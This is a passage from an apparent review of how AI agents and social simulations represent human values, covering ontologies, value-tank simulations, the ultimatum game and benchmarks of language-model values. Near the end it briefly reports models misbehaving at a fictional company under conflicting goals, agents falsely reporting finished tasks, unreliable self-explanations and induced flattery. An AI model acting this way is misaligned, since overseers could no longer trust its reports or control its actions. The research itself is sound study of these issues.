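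The ontology also defines a set of norms as sound if it is both conflict-free and non-redundant. A reasoner can infer that a set is sound if it is already labelled conflict-free and non-redundant, but it can't work out those two labels itself. OWL makes an open-world assumption, so it treats a missing statement as unknown instead of false. A reasoner therefore can't conclude that two airport norms don't conflict just because nobody has recorded a conflict between them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest adding SHACL, a data-checking language that can treat missing statements as false.

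A consistency check would not find every mistake in a model either. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues encoded example taxonomies from Osman and d'Inverno's 2023 draft, which contains the reversed fairness formula, and report no logical inconsistencies. A reasoner would detect this error only if someone had also recorded which members ought to score higher.

Reasoning about importance is even harder. Class membership is all or nothing, so classifying privacy as a value doesn't show how important it is. An ontology can store an importance of 0.9 as data, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found that OWL and SWRL couldn't always combine such numbers, for example to average importances or calculate alignment. Another program then has to do the arithmetic. A common vocabulary doesn't make the numbers comparable either. An importance of 0.8 in a taxonomy and a utility of 8 in a norm-selection model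 are both "quantitative properties", but that label provides no way to convert one into the other.

### From a graph to a patient's values

For a care agency, the most immediate benefit would probably be a record that people can inspect. *Ontologies and knowledge graphs* (2020) describes an ontology of values for a telemedicine system, based on work by students who had analysed the system's design. The ontology keeps the context and initial coding of the data, so patients or engineers could see how a comment came to be classified as an instance of "privacy" and object if the classification was wrong. Edelman and colleagues likewise argue that giving values a formal structure can help people see whether an institution lives up to them, but they add that a system isn't aligned with a norm merely because it represents that norm.

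Recognising a value in a situation doesn't show that a particular patient holds it. ValueNet has separate classes for recognising a value in a situation, judging the situation by that value, and being committed to it. A word or frame that triggers a value is evidence only of recognition, so it doesn't justify the scheduler raising that value's weight for the patient.

None of these studies tested whether an ontology improves an agent's decisions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues left trials in a simulated or deployed system to future work. *Máquinas que saben lo que importa* (Sierra, 2026) presents applications of value-aware engineering in social-network analysis, care robots and clinical decision support. A care robot would be a demanding test because it would have to use a graph of general concepts to work out what one person wants on a particular morning.

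## How do values drive agents in social simulations?

Agents in a social simulation represent people, unlike the agents in earlier sections, which are supposed to respect people's values. A researcher gives many simple agents rules for acting and reacting to one another, runs the program and watches what happens to the group. Values are one possible source of those rules.

### Why simulators use values

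Simulated people need to differ from one another, and values are a convenient way to vary them. Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, in *Simulations with Values*, follow Schwartz in giving every agent the same basic values and varying only the priority each agent gives them. In their view, values mostly guide large decisions, such as changing jobs or moving house, while goals and norms govern everyday behaviour.

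According to *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems* (Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues, 2024), psychological studies suggest that people typically form their values before adulthood and may change them only after a serious crisis or a life-changing event such as moving abroad. A modeller can therefore keep an agent's values fixed while its circumstances change.

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019) argue in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* that values and norms also help people understand a simulation, because people already explain each other's behaviour in those terms. But the link between values and individual actions is weak, and a simulation needs some mechanism that turns values into actions.

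### Values as tanks that drain

Heidari and colleagues use value trees to connect Schwartz's ten values to actions. Each tree starts from one of these values, passes through more concrete ones and ends in actions. In their simulated fishing village, universalism leads to equality and then to donating money to the village council, while power leads to wealth and then to donating nothing. Agents can have different parts of the same tree. For example, one person who cares about the environment buys an electric car, while another, who worries about the chemicals in the battery, uses public transport.

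Each value also has a tank, whose level from 0 to 100 represents how satisfied the value is. The level falls by 5 in every time step (a quarter of a month) and rises when the agent acts for the sake of that value. The importance of the value, written τ and also between 0 and 100, is the level the agent tries to maintain. To decide which tank to fill, the agent calculates

priority = 100 × (τ − level) / τ

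The next table applies this to an invented villager.

| Value | Importance (τ) | Level | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Self-direction | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Tradition | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Universalism | 30 | 33 | −10 |

The villager should act on power, for instance by keeping its money. But the printed selection rule picks the value with the lowest number, which is universalism, the only value whose tank is already full enough. The accompanying text refers to the highest priority, so the formula should probably use "max" instead of "min".

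An action raises the tank's level by (100 − τ) × σ, where τ is the value's importance and σ is 1 for a month in a job, 2 for organising a social event, and 0.2 for attending one or making a donation. The tanks of important values therefore fill more slowly, so agents must act on those values more often. At an importance of 80, a month's work adds 20, which is exactly what drains away in the month's four steps. Above 80, a month in even the right job adds less than drains away. At 100, no action adds anything, so the tank for an agent's most important value would empty and stay empty.

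The importances have to fit Schwartz's circle. With the researchers' preferred setting, the importances of neighbouring values can differ by at most 20, and those of opposite values must add up to between 90 and 110. If universalism has an importance of 70, power must have one between 20 and 40. Like the restriction in the pizza model, this excludes people who care a lot about both values.

Heidari and colleagues compared two versions of the village over about 1,000 steps, or 21 years. Power had an importance of 80 and universalism 30 in one version, while power had 20 and universalism 70 in the other. The power-oriented village had fewer fishers, so less fish reached the factory, the factory had fewer jobs, and more villagers worked elsewhere. The researchers hadn't written any rule linking power to working elsewhere, and finding indirect effects like this is a good reason to run a simulation.

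The validation was qualitative, meaning the researchers checked whether the relations between variables made sense. They expected, for example, that a society with more universalism would be less likely to harm the environment. Yet the universalist village almost always had the maximum number of fishers, because the designers had classified fishing as a way to connect with nature. The published charts show ages, jobs, donations and events but not the fish stock, so readers can't tell from them whether the village meets that standard.

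### Wealth and fairness in the ultimatum game

Mercuur and colleagues compared their agents with data on real people playing the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer demands part of a sum of money and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people have rejected offers as high as 40% of the sum.

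The data consist of 5,950 demands and replies from five earlier experiments, rescaled so that each pair of players divides a sum of 1,000. Players changed partners every round but kept their roles. In the first round, proposers demanded 562 on average, and responders accepted 81% of demands.

The researchers built four models. In one, a learning *homo economicus* wants only money and tends to repeat whatever has paid well. In the norm model, responders accept demands up to the average they have seen, and proposers aim midway between the lowest demand they have seen rejected and the highest they have seen accepted. In the value model, agents weigh wealth against fairness. In the combined model, some agents always follow norms and others always follow their values.

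Each value agent draws its own number *d* from a normal distribution, where *d* is how much more the agent values wealth than fairness. It gives wealth a weight of 1 + 0.5*d* and fairness a weight of 1 − 0.5*d*. Wealth satisfaction is proportional to the money the agent receives, from 0 for nothing to 1 for all 1,000. Fairness satisfaction is 1 at an equal split and falls steadily to 0 when one side gets everything.

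Mercuur and colleagues considered three formulas for combining the weights with the satisfactions, and the choice matters a great deal:

- A weighted sum makes every proposer demand either half or everything. Above 500, each extra unit of money adds 0.001 to the satisfaction of wealth and takes 0.002 from that of fairness, so an agent stops at 500 unless wealth has more than twice the weight of fairness.
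- A difference formula subtracts each satisfaction from its weight. Because the weights always add up to 2, *d* cancels out, and the formula as printed makes every agent demand nothing.
- A division formula divides each weight by the satisfaction of its value and treats the total as a cost to minimise. Neglecting either value is expensive because it means dividing by a number near zero. With equal weights, an agent demands about 586. (This ignores a constant that prevents division by zero.)

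The researchers chose division and searched for the distribution of *d* that came closest to the human averages. The best fit had a mean of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.14, so the average agent cares more about fairness than wealth.

The researchers let the agents play until their behaviour stabilised, then compared the models with people's first round. They did this because they assumed that people arrive at the laboratory having already learned from similar situations in life.

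| | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Learning *homo economicus* | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Norms | 494 | 178 | 50% |
| Values | 561 | 104 | 82% |

Of the models in this table, only the value model fell within the 95% confidence intervals for both human averages, which were 547 to 576 for demands and 76% to 85% for acceptance. The combined model could do equally well, but only with few norm followers.

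The value model may produce these averages for odd reasons. The researchers preferred the division formula because they expected it to produce normally distributed demands, like those of people. Under the printed formula, however, no agent demands less than 500, half the money, because any increase up to that point satisfies both values better. With the fitted distribution, nearly half of the agents would demand exactly 500.

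The rejections are stranger, because about one agent in ten would have a *d* below −2, which gives wealth a negative weight. The model counts a refusal as no wealth and perfect fairness, so such an agent would reject every offer, even an equal split. Unless the program excludes these agents, they account for more than half of the 18% of demands that value agents reject. People do refuse offers they find unfair, but hardly anyone refuses an equal split because they prefer to get nothing.

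Mercuur and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that wealth and fairness are perfectly opposed, citing Schwartz's finding of a strong negative correlation between them. This seems to exclude anyone who cares a lot about both, but it does less harm here than in the fishing village because only the ratio of the weights affects an agent's choices in this game. Someone with weights of 3 and 1 would act just like someone with 1.5 and 0.5. The assumption would matter more if the model included a third value, because caring a lot about both wealth and fairness would then leave that value with less influence.

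### Where the agents failed over repeated rounds

Over ten rounds of the game, human proposers gradually demanded a little more, while acceptance fell a little and then recovered. Mercuur and colleagues gave the learning models a human-like starting point and checked whether their behaviour changed in the same way in rounds two to ten.

Agents in the value model never learn, so they can't adapt their behavior from one round to the next. The *homo economicus* model didn't match the human averages for demands or acceptance rates, although some of its rises and falls resembled those in the human data. The norm model's demands were close to the human ones in almost every round, but its acceptance rate dropped to about half after the first round. Each responder had taken the first demand it saw as the most it would accept, and it rejected the next demand if it was higher, as about half were.

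The combined model matched the human data most often. With about ten norm followers among 32 agents, most of its averages fell within the confidence intervals. But no mixture matched every round, and none reproduced the rise in acceptance after round five. The best mixture also differed by role. A large majority of norm followers gave the best match for proposers, while a majority of value agents gave the best match for responders. The researchers caution against concluding that proposers mainly use norms and responders mainly use values, because the two sides influence each other within a run.

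They conclude, more modestly, that values keep an agent's behaviour steady while norms let it drift. This drift made the agents behave more like people over repeated rounds but less like them in the first-round test.

### Refugee logistics in the Netherlands

A model of the Dutch asylum system uses tanks much like those in the fishing village, but for Schwartz's four broader groups of values instead of all ten. The agents are asylum seekers, the agency that houses them, the immigration service and charities. The designers used interviews and common sense to decide which activities satisfy which values. Football satisfies openness to change, language classes satisfy conservation, work and study satisfy self-enhancement, and volunteering satisfies self-transcendence. Each agent chooses the available activity that most reduces its largest shortfall.

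The model defines an asylum seeker's wellbeing as 100 minus the average shortfall across the four groups. Wellbeing reached about 80 when charities understood what people lacked and offered activities they would attend, the public started out very favourable, and the organisations prioritised self-transcendence and openness to change. It fell to about 20 when there were no charities or nobody wanted the activities they offered.

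Much of this result follows from the model's design. Only volunteering can refill self-transcendence, and it requires a charity. Language classes are open only to people with a residence permit. Someone still waiting for a decision in a town without a charity can therefore satisfy only two of the four value groups, however well the housing agency and the immigration service behave.

The designers and outside experts judged the model's behaviour broadly realistic. When organisations involved in the asylum process tried it, some argued that a language class serves self-enhancement, since it helps people get ahead. They also couldn't tell how the model calculated public opinion. These objections are a problem for forecasting wellbeing, but the designers mainly intended the model to help the organisations discuss how their decisions affect one another. A disagreement about language classes is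 a reasonable way to start that discussion.

### Societies whose values change

All these models use a fixed list of values. In *Modelling Value Change*, De Wildt and van de Poel (2024) wanted to simulate how a society can acquire a new value, as they think happened with sustainability in the 1980s. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they treat values as tools for recognising and solving moral problems. They assign these values to a whole society instead of to individuals.

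In one model, a society uses technologies to meet its needs, and the technologies cause moral problems as side effects. Coal, for instance, provides energy but also pollutes. The society notices such a problem early if it holds the relevant value, and otherwise only when the problem becomes severe. It can then give the value more importance, temporarily or permanently, or look for a better technology. Values that go unused gradually disappear.

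The researchers ran the model 7,168 times with different settings and tested seven hypotheses. They report support for six, including these:

- Societies that forget their values quickly suffer worse moral problems.
- Societies resistant to change cope less well with sudden changes in their needs.
- Societies open to change solve more moral problems but also create more new ones.
- Sudden, large shifts in values are more likely when a society has few values, often only two.

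The seventh concerned lock-in, the continued use of a technology that the society considers unacceptable. De Wildt and van de Poel expected changing values and little innovation to cause it. But lock-in also occurred when there was a lot of innovation, and episodes lasted longer when societies innovated often and changed their values permanently.

Some of the confirmations are less informative than they look. The model assumes that values help a society notice moral problems, so forgetting values unsurprisingly makes the problems worse. The researchers also added the stability of values to their list of phenomena after noticing that values could vanish from the model. They acknowledge that they did not compare the model with real-world data and that it is often hard to tell whether a result comes from the theory or from other modelling choices.

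This model appeared in a special section of the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, which also published the ultimatum-game study. Melnyk and colleagues introduce the section and classify its eight models. Four use Schwartz's theory. Four use empirical data on values, three of them from the European Social Survey and one from interviews. They classify the purpose of four models as illustration, three as exploration of theory and one as analogy. They classify none as prediction, which seems to fairly reflect how far this research had got.

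One of the eight, a model of how people comply with pandemic rules, uses a method that others could copy. The method is to add values to an existing, validated model and measure what changes when they are switched on or off.

### Language-model agents with value profiles

More recent simulations use a language model to propose or choose actions, and some give each agent a profile of ten numbers, one for each of Schwartz's values. Researchers differed widely in what they validated.

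*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) first checks that prompts can control agents' values, then has pairs of agents interact. Pairs with similar values develop more trust and closeness. This matches a known finding about people, though that finding may have been in the language model's training data. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) tests household agents whose value profiles stay fixed while internal needs such as hunger and tiredness change. Its ten scenarios combine five invented personas with two starting conditions.

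A value profile can also have no effect. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) gives each agent ten value weights that add up to 1. The program scores an action by how well it serves each value, then adjusts the score for social norms, fairness and mismatched beliefs between agents. Berga tested this reasoning component alone, with settings that ranged from strongly benevolent to strongly power-seeking. In all 50 runs it chose the same action, a sustainable shared harvest, and only 26.8% of the choices matched the expected ones. Several actions, including doing nothing, had tied for the best score, and the program took the first on its list. In the reported examples, values contributed at most 2.92 points to a score, while the penalty for mismatched beliefs reached 26. Berga expects more variety in the full simulation, where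 emotions and goals change over time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, changed one value at a time instead of setting a whole profile. They placed 25 agents based on GPT-4o in a community where everyone needs resources to survive, and used questionnaires to confirm that the prompts had shifted the agents' values. Removing benevolence from all the agents quickly made the community collapse, whereas removing tradition produced a brief boom. The study is about AI agents, so it doesn't show that a human community would fare the same way.

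Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison with people in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, using 1.1 million records of what 15,571 people did on Yelp, Foursquare and Reddit. In their system, the ten numbers represent how strongly the current situation activates each value, so a long day at work might raise hedonism. A language model proposes several actions, and a separate program trained on human data picks the one that best fits the activated values. They tested the system on users whose data they had kept out of training.

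| Agent | Correct ratings in reviews | Correct locations | Variance of values, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to play a role | 35% | 5% | 10% too high |
| Prompted to reason at length about psychology | 42% | 2% | 41% too low |
| Trained on human behaviour | 43% | 23% | 19% too high |
| Full system with value-based selection | 47% | 32% | 1% too high |

Prompting the agents to reason more made them too alike and pushed their values towards extremes. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also lists too little variety between agents as a limitation of such simulations. This is a serious fault when a simulation uses values to represent differences between people.

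The full system did best on these measures, but most of its gain in accuracy came from training on behaviour. For review ratings, training raised the untrained model's accuracy from 22% to 43%, and value-based selection added four more points. The researchers also measured values with software that infers them from text, without asking the users. The study is therefore better evidence that the system predicts behaviour than that its ten numbers describe the users' values.

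### Does a good fit show that values are at work?

The value model of the ultimatum game matched two averages after the researchers adjusted two numbers and chose among three formulas. With that much freedom, a close match is weak evidence for the mechanism. It is still some evidence, because the *homo economicus* model, with one number to adjust, couldn't match both averages at any setting. Mercuur and colleagues suggest checking the fitted numbers against data on how people's values are distributed, and interviewing players about their reasons.

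There are also many rival explanations. Mercuur and colleagues cite a review of 36 theoretical models that try to explain how people play the first round. They also mention that responders may refuse low offers to build a reputation for toughness, which could explain why behaviour changes over time. The name "fairness" doesn't affect how the program runs, so relabelling it "fear of embarrassment" would give identical results.

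The dictator game, in which the responder cannot refuse, can help separate the explanations. Value agents ignore the risk of refusal when they decide what to demand, so they would demand the same amount in this game. In experiments, people generally keep more for themselves in the dictator game than when the responder can refuse. Some of what the model attributes to proposers' sense of fairness is therefore probably caution about being refused.

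Agents that match a group's behavior don't necessarily match its individuals either. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares language-model agents with people in repeated games on networks, where each player chooses whether to cooperate. As the title indicates, the agents could resemble people collectively without behaving like them individually. Averages in the ultimatum game could hide the same problem.

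For a stronger test, researchers could measure people's values, give each agent one person's profile, and predict that person's choices. They could then shuffle the profiles among the agents. If the predictions were just as good afterwards, the profiles would be contributing nothing. Even a correct mechanism would probably predict individuals poorly, because values predict single actions weakly, but shuffling should still make the predictions worse.

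The mechanism behind agents' behavior matters most when someone uses a simulation to choose a policy. A care agency's simulation, for example, could match past refusals of substitute carers by giving patients either a concern for privacy or a fondness for their regular carers. Only the concern for privacy predicts that more patients would accept a substitute who could read just one page of their record.

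## What changes when the agent is a language model?

Suppose the care agency replaces the scheduler with a language model that reads messages, opens records and books carers. Nobody can look up the weight it gives to privacy, because its behaviour depends on billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can infer its values from what it writes and does, or try to induce values with a prompt or further training, but neither method is fully reliable. A value profile written into a prompt, as in some of the simulations with Schwartz profiles, may not take effect. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), fewer than half of the simulated personas expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations.

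### Values in real conversations

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* sampled 700,000 conversations people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. About 91% used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest used Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3 Opus. Removing conversations that mainly concerned facts left 308,210.

The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to shape a response, even if nobody stated it. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label these values. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 distinct AI values. Software grouped similar values into 266 clusters, those into 26 larger ones, and those into five top-level categories: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal.

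Practical and epistemic values made up over half of all occurrences. The most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Lists of human values contain few entries like "logical coherence", but the researchers found a counterpart in their taxonomy for each of Schwartz's values.

As with values in people's writing, how often a value appears doesn't show how important it is. Harm prevention, for example, appears mainly when Claude resists a request. Claude strongly resisted in only 3% of conversations, but harm prevention may have decided the outcome in many of those.

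The results also depend on the labelling model's instructions. The model found user values in 45% of conversations when the prompt counted only explicit statements, and in 64% when a different prompt asked how Claude had responded to the user's values. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time, but a Claude model was labelling other Claude models' conversations. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) also cautions that the taxonomy reflects assistant-style chats with one model family.

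Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, covers 309,815 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 20 languages. The researchers merged the earlier labels into 339 values and reduced these to four axes, including deference versus caution and warmth versus rigor. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after controlling for the task, the topic and the user's values.

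On an axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If positions on this axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time. Claude also expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian, so two patients making the same request in different languages might get noticeably different replies.

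### Does a model find the value behind a choice?

Suppose a patient has always chosen discreet carers who address her formally over punctual carers who use her first name. She may care about discretion, formality or both. Now she must choose between a discreet carer who uses her first name and a punctual one who addresses her formally. Someone who thinks she values discretion would predict that she will choose the first, and someone who noticed only the formality would predict the second.

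Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built 400 sets of choices on this pattern. They paired eleven values, including justice, fidelity and tradition, with features that crowd workers considered shallow. Each model received 5, 20 or 40 of a user's past choices, then predicted a new choice in which the pairing was reversed. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the shallow feature, so guessing would give 0.5.

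All nine models scored below 0.5, with an average of 0.30. GPT-4.1 mini scored lowest, at 0.23, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 0.40. The others were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and two sizes of Llama 3. More examples didn't help, and larger models did slightly worse overall.

A low score isn't clearly a mistake, because the past choices support both predictions equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always reasonable. They also have no human score for comparison, since the people who checked the scenarios were told which value the user preferred.

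The follow-up results are harder to dismiss. Explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. Yet the models were highly accurate when the researchers told them which values the options expressed. They seem to have had more trouble inferring a value from someone's choices than applying a named one. This is a reason to tell the agency's model that the patient values discretion, instead of just giving it her booking history. However, the tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

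### Values in agent tasks

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could use tools and change data in 394 simulated environments. Each of the 4,335 tasks contains a conflict between two values that the instructions don't mention. The values come from 28 value systems, including Schwartz's, and psychologists checked the tasks.

A language model scored each agent's actions on several items, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. An agent's adherence to a value is its weighted share of the available points, apparently rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The researchers also ranked values by how often each one prevailed in conflicts. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value *v* a strength θ(*v*) such that

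probability that *v* prevails over *u* = θ(*v*) / (θ(*v*) + θ(*u*))

A value with a strength of 3 would therefore prevail over one with a strength of 1 in 75% of conflicts.

The 14 models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Among Schwartz's values, average adherence was highest for security (6.93) and self-direction (6.80) and lowest for hedonism (4.96). In an inventory of 14 everyday values, privacy had the lowest average (3.59) and was among the three lowest for every model. This would worry a care agency, although privacy in that inventory refers more to having time alone than to keeping records confidential.

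Dong and colleagues emphasise how similar the models were, but adherence to individual values could differ greatly. For purity, one of the moral foundations, adherence ranged from 3.27 for Grok 4.20 to 8.40 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, also affected the results. Conformity ranked seventh among Schwartz's values for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a basic harness but second in OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. Across three models and four harnesses, 74% of the ranges for individual values exceeded one point. The researchers consider this comparable to the differences between model families, but they compare changes in single values with differences in averages over many values, which naturally vary less. An agency should still test the complete system it plans to use, because results for the same model in another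 harness may not apply.

### What else changes when a value is trained in?

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) induced 15 values, one at a time, in eight versions of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. They started with pairs of answers to the same prompt and kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to make that answer more likely relative to the other. They also tried prompting the model to express the value. The table shows how often responses expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

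| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-trained | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Nemo, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Mistral Nemo, instruction-trained | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

Inducing one value often induced related ones too, such as innovation with creativity and fairness with justice. Every induced value made the models' language more empathetic and validating, which Arora and colleagues associate with flattery. Inducing privacy made models refuse more harmful requests, while inducing creativity made them refuse fewer and had a larger effect than inducing violence or deception.

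Arora and colleagues measured these side effects with the prompt and training combined. In the instruction-trained models, the prompt was mainly responsible for inducing the value, so it may also have caused many of the side effects. The comparison with violence is also uneven, because the researchers had only 637 training pairs for violence and 30,779 for creativity.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, isolated the effect of training more clearly. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, trained versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 on one value at a time, and measured how the others changed. If a model's score on another value changes from *a* to *a*′, the effect is

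(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) for an increase, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* for a decrease

Suppose training a model on honesty raises its privacy score from 0.6 to 0.7. The effect is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the gap to the maximum score of 1. If the score had instead fallen to 0.45, the effect would be −0.15 / 0.6 = −0.25.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activations for answers that support each value with those for answers that oppose it worked better. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45. The maximum possible is 0.89 for any measure that treats the effect of value A on value B as equal to the effect of B on A.

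This is a reason to be wary of using a value's definition to predict what else training will change. Liu and colleagues didn't test expert-made relations such as Schwartz's circle, which might predict these changes better than similarity of wording does. They regrouped the 266 clusters from *Values in the Wild* using activations, and the new groups predicted side effects better than existing taxonomies of language-model values did.

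### Do models act on the values they state?

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaire and everyday dilemmas in which each possible action expressed a different value. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Questionnaire scores correlated with choices at only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Each correlation covers just ten values, so the difference between models and people means little.

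The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Their average choices also correlated at 0.99 with people's. These choices may be weaker evidence of values than they seem, because some of the actions may simply have been better advice. The language models that wrote the options had to invent an action for power or hedonism in every dilemma, and many of these may have appealed to nobody.

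In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), models first stated which of Schwartz's ten values a reply to someone seeking advice should encourage. They then wrote the reply, either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how well the replies matched the stated values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Direct reply | After reasoning | Random labels |
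|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which treats a value missing from the reply as neutral. A short, sensible reply can't encourage every value the model has endorsed, so it loses points for leaving some out.

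Stated preferences still provide some information about how models behave, however. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to send money to various recipients with a payment tool that always failed. They tended to try more times for recipients they had said they liked. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study that directly compared models' stated and revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence.

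Pressure can also change how an agent behaves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models could send emails and read sensitive information at a fictional company. Models that did well on ordinary safety tests misbehaved once they had this autonomy and faced conflicting goals.

### Can a human questionnaire measure a model's values?

Arora and colleagues object that Schwartz's surveys assume an agent with coherent preferences about the world. An item about wanting to be spoiled, for example, has no obvious meaning for software. *Values in the Wild* similarly doubts that a hedonism score reveals much about a language model.

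*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. It compared their questionnaire scores with the probability that each model would generate particular answers to real users' questions. An earlier study had linked these answers to Schwartz's values using ratings from 681 people. Rankings from two versions of the questionnaire correlated at 0.74 with each other, but at only about 0.3 with rankings from the generated answers.

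Questionnaire items often make it obvious which value they measure, so a model can give consistent and socially desirable answers. When Song and colleagues made the items less obvious, the models answered less consistently. People's questionnaire scores did help predict which of the answers they identified with, so the poor match for models doesn't simply mean the two tests measure unrelated things.

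Other researchers have found stable patterns. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Zhang and Han gave Schwartz's 57-item survey to 30 models. Differences in the models' scores correlated at 0.67 with a pattern in a model's internal activations. *GYROval* also reports reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.96 for Value Portrait, the set of answers that Song and colleagues used. In that test, models rated how close each answer was to their own thoughts.

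These results are compatible. The reliabilities mean that a model with a high rating on one power item, compared with other models, tends to have high ratings on the other power items. Song and colleagues found that this kind of consistency between items disappears in what a model is likely to write. A questionnaire can therefore reliably measure how a model answers questionnaires and still predict its other behaviour poorly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the apparent coherence of models' value profiles depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

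*STONIC* (2026) treats a test's format and scoring software as part of what the test measures, which seems right. A questionnaire may be enough to compare how two models describe themselves, but an agency that wants to know how a model will book carers should test it on bookings.

### What can an explicit representation add?

A written value system gives people a target they can inspect and dispute. It can also change a language model's behaviour, depending on where people put it. Dong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 target rankings of five moral foundations. When the ranking was in a prompt, an average of 1.3 foundations matched their target positions, barely more than the average of one expected from a random order. When the ranking was in a skill, a set of instructions embedded in the harness, the average was 3.7, and GPT-5.4 matched its target exactly. The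 comparison favours skills because the researchers used the best of three harnesses for each model.

An explicit representation of values can also be used to check what the agent does. Rakshit and colleagues built an auditor that compares a reply with the model's stated values and rewrites it where they differ. Two rounds of rewriting raised GPT-4o's score from 0.45 to 0.58. Correcting the model's reasoning instead of its replies had almost no effect. The same labelling software guided the rewrites and scored them, which probably inflated the improvement. But in blind comparisons, excluding ties, people judged the rewritten replies a better match for the target values about two thirds of the time.

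The care agency could protect records with a simpler check. A separate program could block new readers from opening a patient's record without her consent, whatever the language model requests. This check wouldn't depend on the model's values, but it would cover only actions that someone had anticipated. For example, the model could still describe the patient's illness in a message to the substitute carer.

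The check should also use the system's logs instead of the agent's account of what it did. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a two-week trial in which agents sometimes reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. An agent's explanations can also be unreliable, since a model with "privacy" in its prompt can cite privacy as its reason for a decision even if something else determined it.

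A check also cannot correct a badly defined value. If uHelp used the reversed fairness formula to decide who may ask for help, it would block generous members every time, even if the language model running the app could identify this as unfair.

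## What kind of number is the importance of a value?

The agents in earlier sections stored the importance of a value as a rank, a survey rating from −1 to 7, a target level out of 100, or a number between −1 and 1. The meaning of such a number determines which calculations a program may do with it. If a patient gives privacy an 8 and punctuality a 4, she may mean that privacy matters twice as much to her, or only that it matters more.

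### Three kinds of scale

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

| Scale | Permitted change to every number *x* | What keeps its meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that preserves the order | Which number is greater | Hardness of minerals |
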